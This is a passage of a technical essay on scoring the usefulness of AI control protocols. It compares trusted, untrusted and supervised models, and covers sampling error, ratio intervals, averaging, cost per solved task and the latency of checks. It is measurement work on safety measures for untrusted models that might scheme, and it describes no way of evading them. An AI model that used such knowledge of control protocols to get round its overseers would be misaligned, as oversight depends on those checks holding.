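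A score above 1 can also come from an unequal comparison. Suppose a trusted model solves 10% of the tasks in *AgencyBench*, and a supervised system solves 35% when given a second attempt with feedback. If N is GPT-5.2's first-attempt result of 28.1%, U is 1.38, but U falls to 0.58 if N is its second-attempt result of 53.1%. An evaluator who sees a score well above 1 should check whether the unsupervised model had the same number of attempts and the same feedback before concluding that the safety measures improved performance.

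### Perfection at the top

Putting a perfect result at the top would rule out scores above 1, but a perfect result may be unattainable. Wheatcroft points out that observations of today's weather always contain errors, which grow in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, so even a flawless model could not forecast perfectly. A skill score below 1 may therefore suggest room for improvement when the forecast is already as good as the observations allow. Wheatcroft would find it more useful to put the best possible probability forecast at the top, but nobody knows what it would score.

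N partly avoids this problem, because a real system has reached it. A milder version remains, because safety measures strong enough to satisfy the operator may always lose some honest work, and then no acceptable system can reach 1. The missing 0.20 in the running example could be waste that better engineering would remove, or a loss that is unavoidable at that level of safety. U doesn't distinguish the two, and the best score available at a given level of safety is unknown, like Wheatcroft's best possible forecast.

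### The Atari baselines

For years, AI researchers tested game-playing agents on several dozen Atari video games and scored them on each game with the same formula as U. A player who pressed buttons at random scored 0 percent, and a human tester scored 100 percent. Rainbow, a leading agent of the late 2010s, had a median score of about 200 percent, and researchers described such agents as superhuman.

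Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the human world records for 58 of the games. The median record was about 4,400 percent on the usual scale. When they set each record to 100 percent instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2 percent, though its play hadn't changed. Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

The time limit may have been unfair to the agents. Human players set their records over several hours, while most tests stopped an agent after 30 minutes. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, where an agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter training rules and found a median of 2.6 percent with the 30-minute limit and 2.8 percent without it. The limit affected scores in some games, but it does not explain why the typical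 result was so far below the record.

The dispute continued with later agents. DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human tester in all 57 games of the standard set, but Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, counted at least 35 human records that no leading agent had broken. Changing the top of the scale could also change which agent came first. Fan reports that on the usual scale the agent MuZero had a higher median than GDI-H³, an agent Fan had helped to develop, but on the records scale it had a lower one. The order of agents within a single game stays the same, but using records lengthens the scale far more in some games than in others, so the order of their medians across all games can change.

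Each baseline suits a different claim. Comparison with a human tester is enough to show that an agent plays better than an ordinary person, but calling it "superhuman" requires comparison with the records. In control, using a score near 1 to claim that safety measures barely reduce usefulness requires an N from a serious attempt to get good work out of the untrusted model. A casual run with a low cap is too weak a baseline for that claim, just as the human tester is for "superhuman".

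### When both ends move

Even if evaluators agree on how to choose the ends, the models at those ends will improve. For a given loss of success to the safety measures,

U = 1 − loss / gap

where the loss is N − S and the gap is N − T. In every row below, the safety measures cost 8 points.

| Change from the running example | T | N | S | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 62% | 40 | 0.80 |
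| Better trusted model | 50% | 70% | 62% | 20 | 0.60 |
| Better untrusted model | 30% | 90% | 82% | 60 | 0.87 |
| Both better by 20 points | 50% | 90% | 82% | 40 | 0.80 |

Only the trusted model has changed in the second row, but the score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. A reader who saw those scores in successive years might conclude that the safety measures had become more of a burden. To keep a score of 0.80 with a gap of 20 points, the evaluator would have to halve the loss to 4 points.

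The gaps in published evaluations differ even more. The gap was 56 points in the 2025 evaluation that Bhatt described, and 23.3 points on the main task set that Pramod and colleagues used a year later. The tasks also differed, so nobody can say how much of the drop comes from better trusted models.

The gap could shrink or widen. On a fixed test, it must eventually shrink if trusted models keep improving, because N cannot exceed 100 percent. On harder tests with large budgets, it may widen. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones, so the difference between them depends partly on the budget cap. The gap may also widen if operators trust only models that are too weak to scheme, because T may stall while untrusted models keep improving. A constant loss of 8 points would then produce a higher U each year even if the safety measures did not improve.

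An evaluator could keep 0 and 1 fixed over time by continuing to use the old models as reference points. On the first row's scale, the system in the last row would score (82 − 30) / 40 = 1.30. Such scores would track how much work operators get from supervised AI over the years, but a rise could come from better models, lighter safety measures, or both. Only a test on the same models and tasks can separate the two effects.

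One reply is that the ends of the scale should move because the operator's real alternatives move too. Murphy's rule that the reference should change as better simple methods appear supports this, and so does the table. When the trusted model improves from 30 to 50 percent, the untrusted model brings the operator only 12 extra correct results per 100 tasks instead of 32, which weakens the case for accepting its risk. U also falls, but only by a quarter, while the benefit falls by more than half.

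The reply holds for an operator who is choosing between today's models. It doesn't justify comparing U between years, because a change in U still has three possible causes. It also assumes that the scores at 0 and 1 change only when the operator's alternatives do. If an evaluator raises the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million between two tests, T and N may both rise a good deal, even though an operator who has always run the models at 50 million has the same choice as before.

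## Sampling error and averaging

T, N and S are estimates from a limited sample. If an evaluator repeated the running example on 200 new tasks of the same kind, the three systems would probably not solve exactly 60, 140 and 124 tasks again. U divides one difference between these estimates by another, so it is much less certain than the success rates themselves.

### The standard error of U

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p) / n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing it next to every score. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for T and N and 3.4 for S.

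Small errors in the three rates, written ΔT, ΔN and ΔS, change U by approximately

ΔU ≈ (ΔS − U × ΔN − (1 − U) × ΔT) / (N − T)

An error in S moves U by its full size divided by the gap. An error in N counts in proportion to U, and an error in T in proportion to 1 − U, because a score close to one end of the scale depends mostly on that end. If the three systems ran on separate samples of tasks, the errors are independent and their squares add up:

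SE(U) ≈ √(SE(S)² + U² × SE(N)² + (1 − U)² × SE(T)²) / (N − T)

In the running example, the square root is 0.0435, and dividing it by the gap of 0.40 gives a standard error of about 0.11. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so for U = 0.80 it runs from roughly 0.59 to 1.01. The safety measures might remove none of the untrusted model's advantage or about two fifths of it.

Now suppose T = 60%, N = 70% and S = 68%. U is still 0.80 and the square root hardly changes, at 0.0425, but the gap between T and N is only 0.10, so the standard error is about 0.43 and the range runs from −0.03 to 1.63. For a standard error of 0.05, the evaluator would need about 950 tasks per system in the running example and about 14,500 with the narrower gap.

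The formula also shows where extra tasks help most. In the running example, S contributes 62 percent of the squared error, N 36 percent and T 2 percent. When U is high, an error in N matters almost as much as an error in S, yet evaluators sometimes treat reference scores as exact. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises that baselines "should themselves be statistically robust".

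### Using the same tasks

Evaluators can narrow the range at no extra cost by running all three systems on the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every system, so a sample with too many of them lowers T, N and S together, and much of the error cancels. Miller calls this a "free" reduction when two models answer the same questions, and it works for three systems too. For each task, write t, n and s for the results of the trusted model, the untrusted model and the supervised system, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and calculate

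d = s − U × n − (1 − U) × t

The standard error of U is then the standard deviation of d, divided by the gap and by the square root of the number of tasks.

The table gives two invented patterns that both fit the running example. With full overlap, the untrusted model solves every task the trusted model solves, and the supervised system only loses tasks. With partial overlap, each system solves some tasks that the others don't.

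| Trusted | Untrusted | Supervised | d | Tasks, full overlap | Tasks, partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solves | solves | solves | 0 | 60 | 46 |
| fails | solves | solves | 0.2 | 64 | 66 |
| fails | solves | fails | −0.8 | 16 | 24 |
| solves | solves | fails | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| fails | fails | solves | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| solves | fails | solves | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| solves | fails | fails | −0.2 | 0 | 6 |
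| fails | fails | fails | 0 | 60 | 42 |

Partial overlap reduces the standard error from 0.11 to 0.07, giving a range of 0.66 to 0.94. Full overlap reduces it to 0.045, giving a range of 0.71 to 0.89. An ordinary success rate of 64 out of 80 has the same standard error, because only the 80 tasks on which the two models' results differ provide information about U. With the 10-point gap, full overlap would reduce the standard error from 0.43 to 0.09. If an evaluator publishes only T, N and S, readers cannot tell which of these cases applies.

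Repeated runs help too, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that a second run of every question cuts the variance (the squared standard error) of a model's score by a third. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions could reliably detect a difference between two models of 13.2 points or more with one run per question, and 7.5 points or more with ten. The safety measures in the running example lower the score by 8 points, so a single run on 200 tasks could easily miss that loss.

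Related tasks increase sampling error. If 200 tasks are 20 variations on each of ten problems, they carry less information than 200 separate problems. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

How much of this error matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. An operator who wants to know how much work a supervised system will do next month needs the wider ranges given here. For a claim about these 200 tasks alone, only the variation between runs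 matters.

### When the gap could be zero

The standard error formula approximates U as a linear function of the sampling errors. This is reasonable when the gap is many times its own standard error, as in the running example with separate samples, where it is 8.7 times as large. When the gap is 10 points, it is only 2.1 times as large, so the true gap could be close to zero and the true U could be very large.

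Fieller's method (1940) avoids dividing by the gap. If the true score were u, then S − uN − (1 − u)T would differ from zero only by chance. The method keeps every u for which this quantity is within 1.96 times its standard error of zero.

Franz (2007) explains the result geometrically in *Ratios*. In a plot with the gap on the horizontal axis and the supervised system's lead over the trusted model on the vertical axis, U is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty in both quantities, and the plausible values of U are the slopes of all the lines from the origin that touch or cross the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, one of those lines is vertical and the slopes have no limit.

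| Separate samples of 200 tasks | U | Range from the standard error | Fieller's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 30%, N = 70%, S = 62% | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.01 | 0.60 to 1.04 |
| T = 60%, N = 70%, S = 68% | 0.80 | −0.03 to 1.63 | −0.33 to 5.33 |
| T = 61%, N = 70%, S = 68% | 0.78 | −0.14 to 1.70 | everything except −5.5 to −1.4 |

In the last row, the trusted model solves two more tasks than in the row above. The gap is no longer significantly different from zero, and the test provides almost no information about U.

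The method must allow unbounded ranges because, by a theorem Franz cites, any method that never produces one can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Publishing U only when the range is bounded doesn't solve this, because it selects tests in which the measured gap happened to be large. When the gap is less than about two standard errors from zero, it is better to report the three success rates and leave U out.

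A bootstrap is useful when the data are too complicated for a simple formula, such as when tasks earn partial credit or come in related groups. The evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each task's three results together, and recalculates U. If tasks are related, the evaluator draws whole groups instead. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the U values form the range. The ordinary bootstrap also fails when the gap is close to zero, because it can't produce an unbounded range. Franz describes a version by Hwang that resamples Fieller's test quantity instead of the ratio, which avoids this problem.

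### Error bars on small tests

Advice on calculating intervals for the success rates themselves has changed since 2024. Miller recommended the simple formula and considered the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that the simple formula relies on large samples, while specialized tests often have fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and the bootstrap also did poorly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method designed for success rates.

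*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for tests with fewer than 100 items. Bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow in almost every case. For the difference between two systems on the same pass-or-fail tasks, none reached its stated confidence level, even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for single success rates and a method by Bonett and Price for those differences. Arawjo also cites a survey in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

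With 200 tasks, the simple formula is usually adequate unless the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. In the 2025 control evaluation that Bhatt described, the trusted model solved none of 257 tasks. The simple formula then gives T a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never solve such a task. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.5 percent.

Comparing two supervised systems is easier than estimating either one's U. If they share T and N, the one with the higher S has the higher U, so the evaluator can test the difference in success rates and ignore the uncertainty in the gap. Even then, a system that solves 62 percent of 200 tasks is not clearly better than one that solves 54 percent of another 200, because the 8-point difference has a standard error of 4.9 points.

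### Bias in small samples

Chance errors might at least be expected to cancel out over many tests. For a ratio they don't quite do so. Wheatcroft demonstrates this with two equally good weather forecasters, each of whose forecasts equals the true outcome plus a random error of the same typical size. The true skill score of one relative to the other is 0. With N forecasts each (N here being a number of forecasts), the average skill score is

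1 − N / (N − 2)

For two equally accurate forecasters, the average skill score is −0.25 with 10 forecasts, −0.04 with 50 and −0.01 with 200. The difference between their squared errors averages exactly zero at every sample size. The skill score is biased because it divides by the reference forecaster's squared error. If that error is measured at half its true size, the ratio doubles, but if it is measured at one and a half times its true size, the ratio falls by only a third. Someone who uses skill scores to test for a difference will therefore conclude too often that the reference forecaster is better.

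The same reasoning applies to U, with a less predictable direction. For separate samples, the bias is approximately

(U × SE(N)² − (1 − U) × SE(T)²) / (N − T)²

This is +0.004 in the running example, which is too small to need correcting, and +0.06 with the 10-point gap. Both are small next to the standard errors, which are 0.11 and 0.43 respectively. Strictly speaking, U has no average over repeated tests, because the two models would tie in some of them. With the 10-point gap, the trusted model would match or beat the untrusted one in about 2 percent of tests. The plain difference S − T doesn't have this problem, and its average over many tests is the true difference.

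### Scaling averages or averaging scaled scores

Suppose that the 200 tasks consist of 100 hard ones and 100 easy ones.

| Group | T | N | S | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard tasks | 10% | 80% | 70% | 70 | 0.86 |
| 100 easy tasks | 50% | 60% | 54% | 10 | 0.40 |
| All 200 | 30% | 70% | 62% | 40 | 0.80 |

Averaging the success rates and then scaling the average gives 0.80, while scaling each group's rate first and then averaging the two scores gives 0.63.

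A short derivation shows how the two are related. Let w be a group's share of the tasks, and mark its own rates with a subscript g. The overall lead and the overall gap are both weighted sums over the groups:

U = Σ w(S_g − T_g) / Σ w(N_g − T_g)

Since S_g − T_g equals U_g × (N_g − T_g), this becomes

U = Σ w(N_g − T_g) × U_g / Σ w(N_g − T_g)

Scaling the averages is equivalent to taking a weighted mean of the group scores, with each group's weight proportional to its share of the tasks times its gap. The hard tasks make up half of the test but get seven eighths of the weight, because their gap is seven times that of the easy tasks. This suits an operator who values every correct result equally, since 70 of the 80 correct results that the untrusted model adds come from the hard tasks. However, the weights also depend partly on the two models' abilities, which matters when the operator's real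 work has a different mix of tasks.

Averaging the scaled scores weights each kind of task equally, but the average becomes unstable as the gap between the trusted and untrusted models' results on any one kind of task narrows. In the next table, only the trusted model's result on the easy tasks changes.

| Easy tasks solved by the trusted model | U on easy tasks | Average of the two scores | U from averaged rates |
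|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 59 | −5.00 | −2.07 | 0.77 |
| 60 | undefined | undefined | 0.77 |
| 61 | 7.00 | 3.93 | 0.77 |

At 60 tasks, the trusted and untrusted models tie, so the formula divides by zero. With one task more or fewer, the average score is −2.07 in one case and 3.93 in the other, while the score calculated from averaged rates is 0.77 in both.

Scaling each task separately is even worse, because the two models tie on every pass-or-fail task that both solve or both fail. With full overlap, they tie on 120 of the 200 tasks in the running example. Leaving out the ties would hide some of the tasks lost to the safety measures. If both models can solve 10 of the 16 lost tasks, the supervised system still solves 74 of the 80 tasks on which the models differ, and it would score 0.93 instead of 0.80.

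Physics teachers have the same choice with normalized gain. They can scale the class averages, as Hake did, or scale each student's result and then average the scaled results. McKagan and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by as much as 10 percent, and that the differences are larger in small classes. A student with full marks before the course makes the second method divide by zero, so researchers have to drop that student or change the formula. Most published studies don't state which method they used, and some print the formula for one but use the other.

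### Means, medians and interquartile means

Researchers who tested agents on Atari games had to scale each game's scores, because points in one game are not comparable with points in another. They then needed a way to summarize dozens of scaled scores.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined the mean and median, the usual summaries of scores across games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. A few extreme games could dominate the mean. Two agents scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*, and a single score of 50 adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games. The median resists such outliers, but an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

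The median was also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times each on a 26-game test for which most papers had reported three or five runs. They estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, more than was feasible for most research projects. The median was also biased. One agent's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which was more than a third of its average lead over another agent.

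Their preferred summary was the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It needed far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement, and it was less sensitive to outliers than the mean. They paired it with a bootstrap that resamples the runs within each game. This doesn't really conflict with the later warnings about bootstraps on small tests, because ten runs of each of 26 games give 260 scores, and the resulting range covers only new runs of the same games.

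Control evaluators rarely need trimming. Success is measured the same way in every group of tasks, so they can average the raw success rates across groups before scaling, and no single group can push the result to 50. Trimming would also remove the kinds of task where the safety measures reduce usefulness most, which an operator would want to know about.

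## Money and waiting time

U is calculated from the number of solved tasks and doesn't include the money or time the operator spent on them. If the supervised system in the running example needed ten times as much computing and took until the next morning to solve the same 124 of the 200 tasks, U would still be 0.80.

Systems with similar scores can differ a lot in cost. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared AI agents on long research and engineering tasks. Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, and running it cost an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 for $33.00. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, and that evaluators should publish the price of running each test.

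### Cost per solved task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine spending and success in one figure, the expected spending needed to get one correct result:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt succeeds with probability R, the operator needs 1/R attempts on average and pays for each. The prices per attempt in the table are invented.

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per solved task |
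|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | $0.10 | 30% | $0.33 |
| Untrusted model without safety measures | $1.00 | 70% | $1.43 |
| Supervised system | $1.60 | 62% | $2.58 |

The supervised system keeps 80 percent of the gap between the two models, but each solved task costs about 81 percent more than with the untrusted model alone. The higher price per attempt multiplies the cost by 1.60, and the lower success rate multiplies it by another 1.13. Only the lower success rate affects U, so if better engineering cut the price of a supervised attempt to $1.10, the cost of a solved task would fall from $2.58 to $1.77 and U would not change.

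The trusted model costs the least per correct result, at 33 cents. For an operator who already uses it, the more relevant figure is the cost of each extra correct result. Per 100 tasks, the untrusted model without safety measures solves 40 more than the trusted model and costs $90 more, or $2.25 per extra result. The supervised system solves 32 more than the trusted model and costs $150 more, or $4.69 per extra result, so the safety measures more than double this cost.

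The formula assumes that repeated attempts at a task are independent. This doesn't matter if the operator tries every task once, because $320 for 124 solved tasks is $2.58 each whatever the pattern of failures. But if the operator keeps retrying, the formula can greatly underestimate the cost. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each easy task and a 10 percent chance of solving each hard one, and half of the tasks are hard. Its overall success rate is 50 percent, so at $1 per attempt the formula gives $2 per solved task. Retrying until every task is solved would cost $1.11 for an easy task and $10 for a hard one, an average of $5.56. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the success rate separately for each problem, which gives an infinite cost for any problem the model never solves.

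Real tasks differ this much in how likely an attempt is to solve them. In the software repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, 21 percent of tasks remained unsolved after eight attempts. If every task had had the same 67 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, almost none would have remained.

The operator also needs a way to recognize success in order to know when to stop retrying. Erol and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cheap model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions. With four options it is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer costs, on average, four times the price of one attempt. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the guesser's cost per correct answer was about $0.0002. The lowest figure for any genuine model was $8.07, which includes the price of a human expert for questions the model couldn't answer. But the guesses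 are useless in practice, because the operator would already need to know the answers to pick out the right ones.

Checking results also costs money, and the operator pays for a check after every attempt, including failed ones. Adding that cost to the price per attempt changes the comparison.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Trusted model | Untrusted model | Supervised system | Supervised compared with untrusted |
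|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $0.33 | $1.43 | $2.58 | +81% |
| $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.14 | $3.39 | +58% |
| $2.00 | $7.00 | $4.29 | $5.81 | +35% |

When each check costs $2.00, the trusted model goes from cheapest to most expensive because it needs more than three attempts per success. The safety measures also become a smaller share of the total cost.

Some of the cost of checking an agent's work comes before its first attempt at a task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents running on a small local device used a few tens of kilojoules of electricity per solved task, or roughly a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. The largest cost, which was not measured, was the labor of writing and calibrating a check for each new type of task.

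### Do extra steps pay for themselves?

Safety measures add steps to an attempt, so it helps to know whether extra steps are generally worth their cost. Erol and colleagues tested ten models on six sets of questions, from two-digit addition to competition mathematics. They used up to 128 questions per set and ran each model eight times on every question. They also estimated what a human expert would charge, from 2 cents for an addition to $58 for a graduate-level science question. For each question, they took the cheapest way to get a correct answer from either a model or the expert.

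They tried three additions on the six models that had no special training in reasoning:

- Majority voting, in which a model answers three or four times and the most common answer wins, did not lower the cost on any of the six sets.
- Self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, lowered the cost by 25 percent on the science questions and by 7 percent on questions about social bias, but not at all on the other four sets.
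- A method that has the model estimate a token budget and then keep to it lowered the cost on all six sets, by between 0.2 and 67 percent.

So the only method that helped everywhere was the one designed to make the model write less.

The result for voting follows from arithmetic. A vote among k answers can be right only if at least one of them is right, which has a probability of at most k times R. Since the vote also costs k times as much as a single answer, its cost per correct result can't be lower than that of retrying, as long as recognizing success is free. But people use voting mostly where they can't recognize success. The finding is therefore a good reason not to vote on programming tasks with reliable automatic tests, but a much weaker reason when checking an answer is expensive.

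By the same arithmetic, an extra step that raises the price of an attempt by 60 percent pays for itself only if it also raises the success rate by at least 60 percent, for example from 40 to 64 percent. Safety measures aren't meant to raise the success rate, so they will almost never pay for themselves in this way. An operator who adopts them pays for the added inference in exchange for protection.

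### Inference beside human work

A dollar or two of inference arguably matters little when a person would charge far more for the same work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4 and 10 percent as much. These are prices per attempt, and agents fail more often. Even so, an agent that cost $2.39 per attempt and succeeded half the time would cost $4.78 per solved task, less than a fifth of the human price.

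If a person does every task the AI system fails and charges H for each, the average task costs C + (1 − R) × H, where C is the price of an AI attempt and R is the fraction of tasks the system solves. That is less than H exactly when C / R, the cost per solved task, is less than H. So using the system saves money whenever a person charges more than the system's cost per solved task.

The table applies this to 100 tasks at two prices for human work, $24.79 and $2.06. Erol and colleagues estimate the lower price for a six-minute customer service request. The table assumes that checking is free.

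| Who tries each task first | Total if a person charges $24.79 | Total if a person charges $2.06 |
|---|---|---|
| The person | $2,479 | $206 |
| Trusted model | $1,745 | $154 |
| Untrusted model without safety measures | $844 | $162 |
| Supervised system | $1,102 | $238 |

The reply holds when human work is expensive. The safety measures then add $258 to the bill, of which only $60 is for inference. The other $198 pays a person to do the eight tasks that the safety measures lose, and U counts those tasks. When human work is cheap, the supervised system costs more than using no AI, even though its U is 0.80. It beats the trusted model only if a person charges more than $4.69 per task, the price of each extra correct result calculated earlier.

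Inference also saves less money compared with human work near the limit of what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a METR chart to work out what agents cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit. Ord cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high.

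A 60 percent surcharge for safety measures would add about $8 an hour to GPT-5's shorter tasks and $72 an hour to its longer ones. An operator could ignore $8 but not $72, especially since the model would fail half of the longer tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen very fast, so these dollar amounts are already dated. The steep rise in hourly cost near the limit of a model's ability may last longer, since operators can use the savings to attempt harder tasks.

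In some work, inference is only a small part of the cost. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, compute for experiments was around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Raising the remaining cost by 60 percent would add only 6 to 18 percent to the total. However, if the safety measures cause a run to fail, the operator also loses the money spent on its experiments.

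### How long a check holds up a task

The time a check takes can be very different from the time it adds to a task. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes blocking checks, which finish before the main agent starts, from parallel checks, which run alongside it. The guide recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when a quick response matters more than avoiding wasted work. Parallel checks give less protection because, as OpenAI notes elsewhere, the model may already have spent tokens or used tools by the time a check stops it.

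If a task has 400 steps and the model waits for a 6-second check after each one, the checks add 400 × 6 = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. If each check runs while the model prepares its next step, the delay depends on how quickly the model prepares each step.

| Model's time per step | Task without checks | Added by blocking checks | Added by checks that run during the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
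| 10 seconds | 67 minutes | 40 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 27 minutes | 40 minutes | 13 minutes |

The slower model takes longer over each step than the check does, so only the check after the last step causes a delay. The faster model waits 2 seconds at almost every step. If an evaluator reports only that a check takes 6 seconds, any of the four results is possible.

Operators can also run several checks at the same time, which NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends when the checks don't depend on one another. Three blocking checks of 6 seconds each would delay the 400-step task by two hours if run in sequence, but by 40 minutes if run in parallel, at the same cost. Erol and colleagues similarly note that majority voting never lowers the cost in dollars but takes about as long as a single answer if the votes run in parallel. Human approval can cause much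 longer delays. OpenAI's guide describes how developers can store a paused run and resume it once someone has decided, so a task may wait overnight for a one-minute review if no one is available sooner.

A delay affects U only if the test has a time limit. With a 90-minute limit, the slower model would succeed without blocking checks but fail with them, because they bring its time to 107 minutes. If the test caps tokens but not time, the delay doesn't affect the score.

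The cost of a 40-minute delay depends on what people do in the meantime. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents took 88 percent less time than people on tasks that both completed. At that speed, an agent would need just under an hour for a task that takes a person eight hours. Adding 40 minutes of checks would bring the total to about a fifth of the person's time. The delay costs $80 if an engineer who costs $120 an hour sits idle during the checks, but nothing if the engineer starts the task before going home.

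### What buyers pay for speed

AI companies now sell speed separately, which is some evidence of its value. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. It cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $5 and $25 (Willison, *Claude*, 2026). According to Finout, a cloud cost management company, the fast price fell to $10 and $50 with the release of Opus 4.8 in May, while the standard price stayed the same.

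The premium has stayed at about that level. In November Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for fast mode on Opus 5.5, and $16 and $80 on Fable 5.2. Its discounts for reused input imply standard input prices of $4 and $8, so fast mode cost twice as much on both models. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* likewise offers up to 2.5 times the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol, for $10 and $60.

The premium for faster output is worthwhile if the time saved is worth more than the extra charge. Suppose a model takes an hour to write the output for a job and the tokens cost $10. At 2.5 times the speed, the job takes 36 minutes less. Doubling the price adds $10, which is worthwhile if an hour saved is worth more than about $17. At six times the price, the extra $50 was worthwhile only if an hour saved was worth more than about $83.

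Fast mode could cancel out the delay from safety measures. If the slower model in the 400-step example spends all 10 seconds of each step writing, fast mode cuts each step to 4 seconds and saves 40 minutes, which is as long as the blocking checks add. At the prices in the running example, doubling the untrusted model's $1.00 cost would raise the cost of a supervised attempt to $2.60 and the cost per solved task to $4.19. The untrusted model alone at normal speed costs $1.43 per solved task, about a third as much.

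List prices are weak evidence about demand, however. Anthropic has extended fast mode to newer models, so presumably some customers buy it, but the price doesn't show how many do or why the premium fell. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the service, or too few customers may have paid six times the standard price. Customers also aren't simply buying a fixed amount of saved time. Anthropic's *Fast mode* advertises "up to" 2.5 times the output speed but says the wait before an answer begins improves little. OpenAI's price includes a guaranteed minimum speed for large business customers, so they pay partly for reliability.

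The buyers probably aren't typical of all operators either. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Many customers are willing to wait for a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists batch processing, for work that isn't urgent, at $2.50 and $12.50, and fast mode at $30 and $150. This twelvefold price range for the same model suggests that no single price per minute would suit every operator.

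### Delay and productivity

Experiments on people waiting for computers could give a more direct estimate, but their results conflict. In the early 1980s, Doherty and Thadhani of IBM reported that programmers completed 180 transactions an hour when the computer took 3 seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. The time per transaction fell by about 10 seconds. The computer's faster response accounted for only 2.7 of those seconds, and the rest came from the programmers working faster, perhaps because long waits had interrupted their train of thought.

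Doherty and Thadhani also described a case from the US National Institutes of Health, where growing demand had slowed the average response to 4 seconds. The average work session lengthened from 32 to 48 minutes, and the lost time cost an estimated $900,000 a month, 15 times the added cost of a faster processor. IBM sold such processors, so it had an interest in these findings, and some of the comparisons did not isolate the effect of response time. One team finished a project with 39 percent less labor than expected after its response time improved, but its members had also received their own terminals.

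Controlled experiments have had mixed results on how delays affect people's work. In *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2020), people followed instructions from a device one step at a time. Added delays slowed their own work on each step, even after subtracting the delay, and at the longest delays the slowdown persisted. *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024) found no significant overall effect, and participants with longer delays finished almost a minute sooner than those without.

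In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested delays closer to those of today's AI systems. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin its answer. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent, how often they copied text or how hard they found the work. People who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful. But Tan and colleagues paid participants to finish three assigned tasks, which discouraged giving up, and didn't measure the quality of the finished work.

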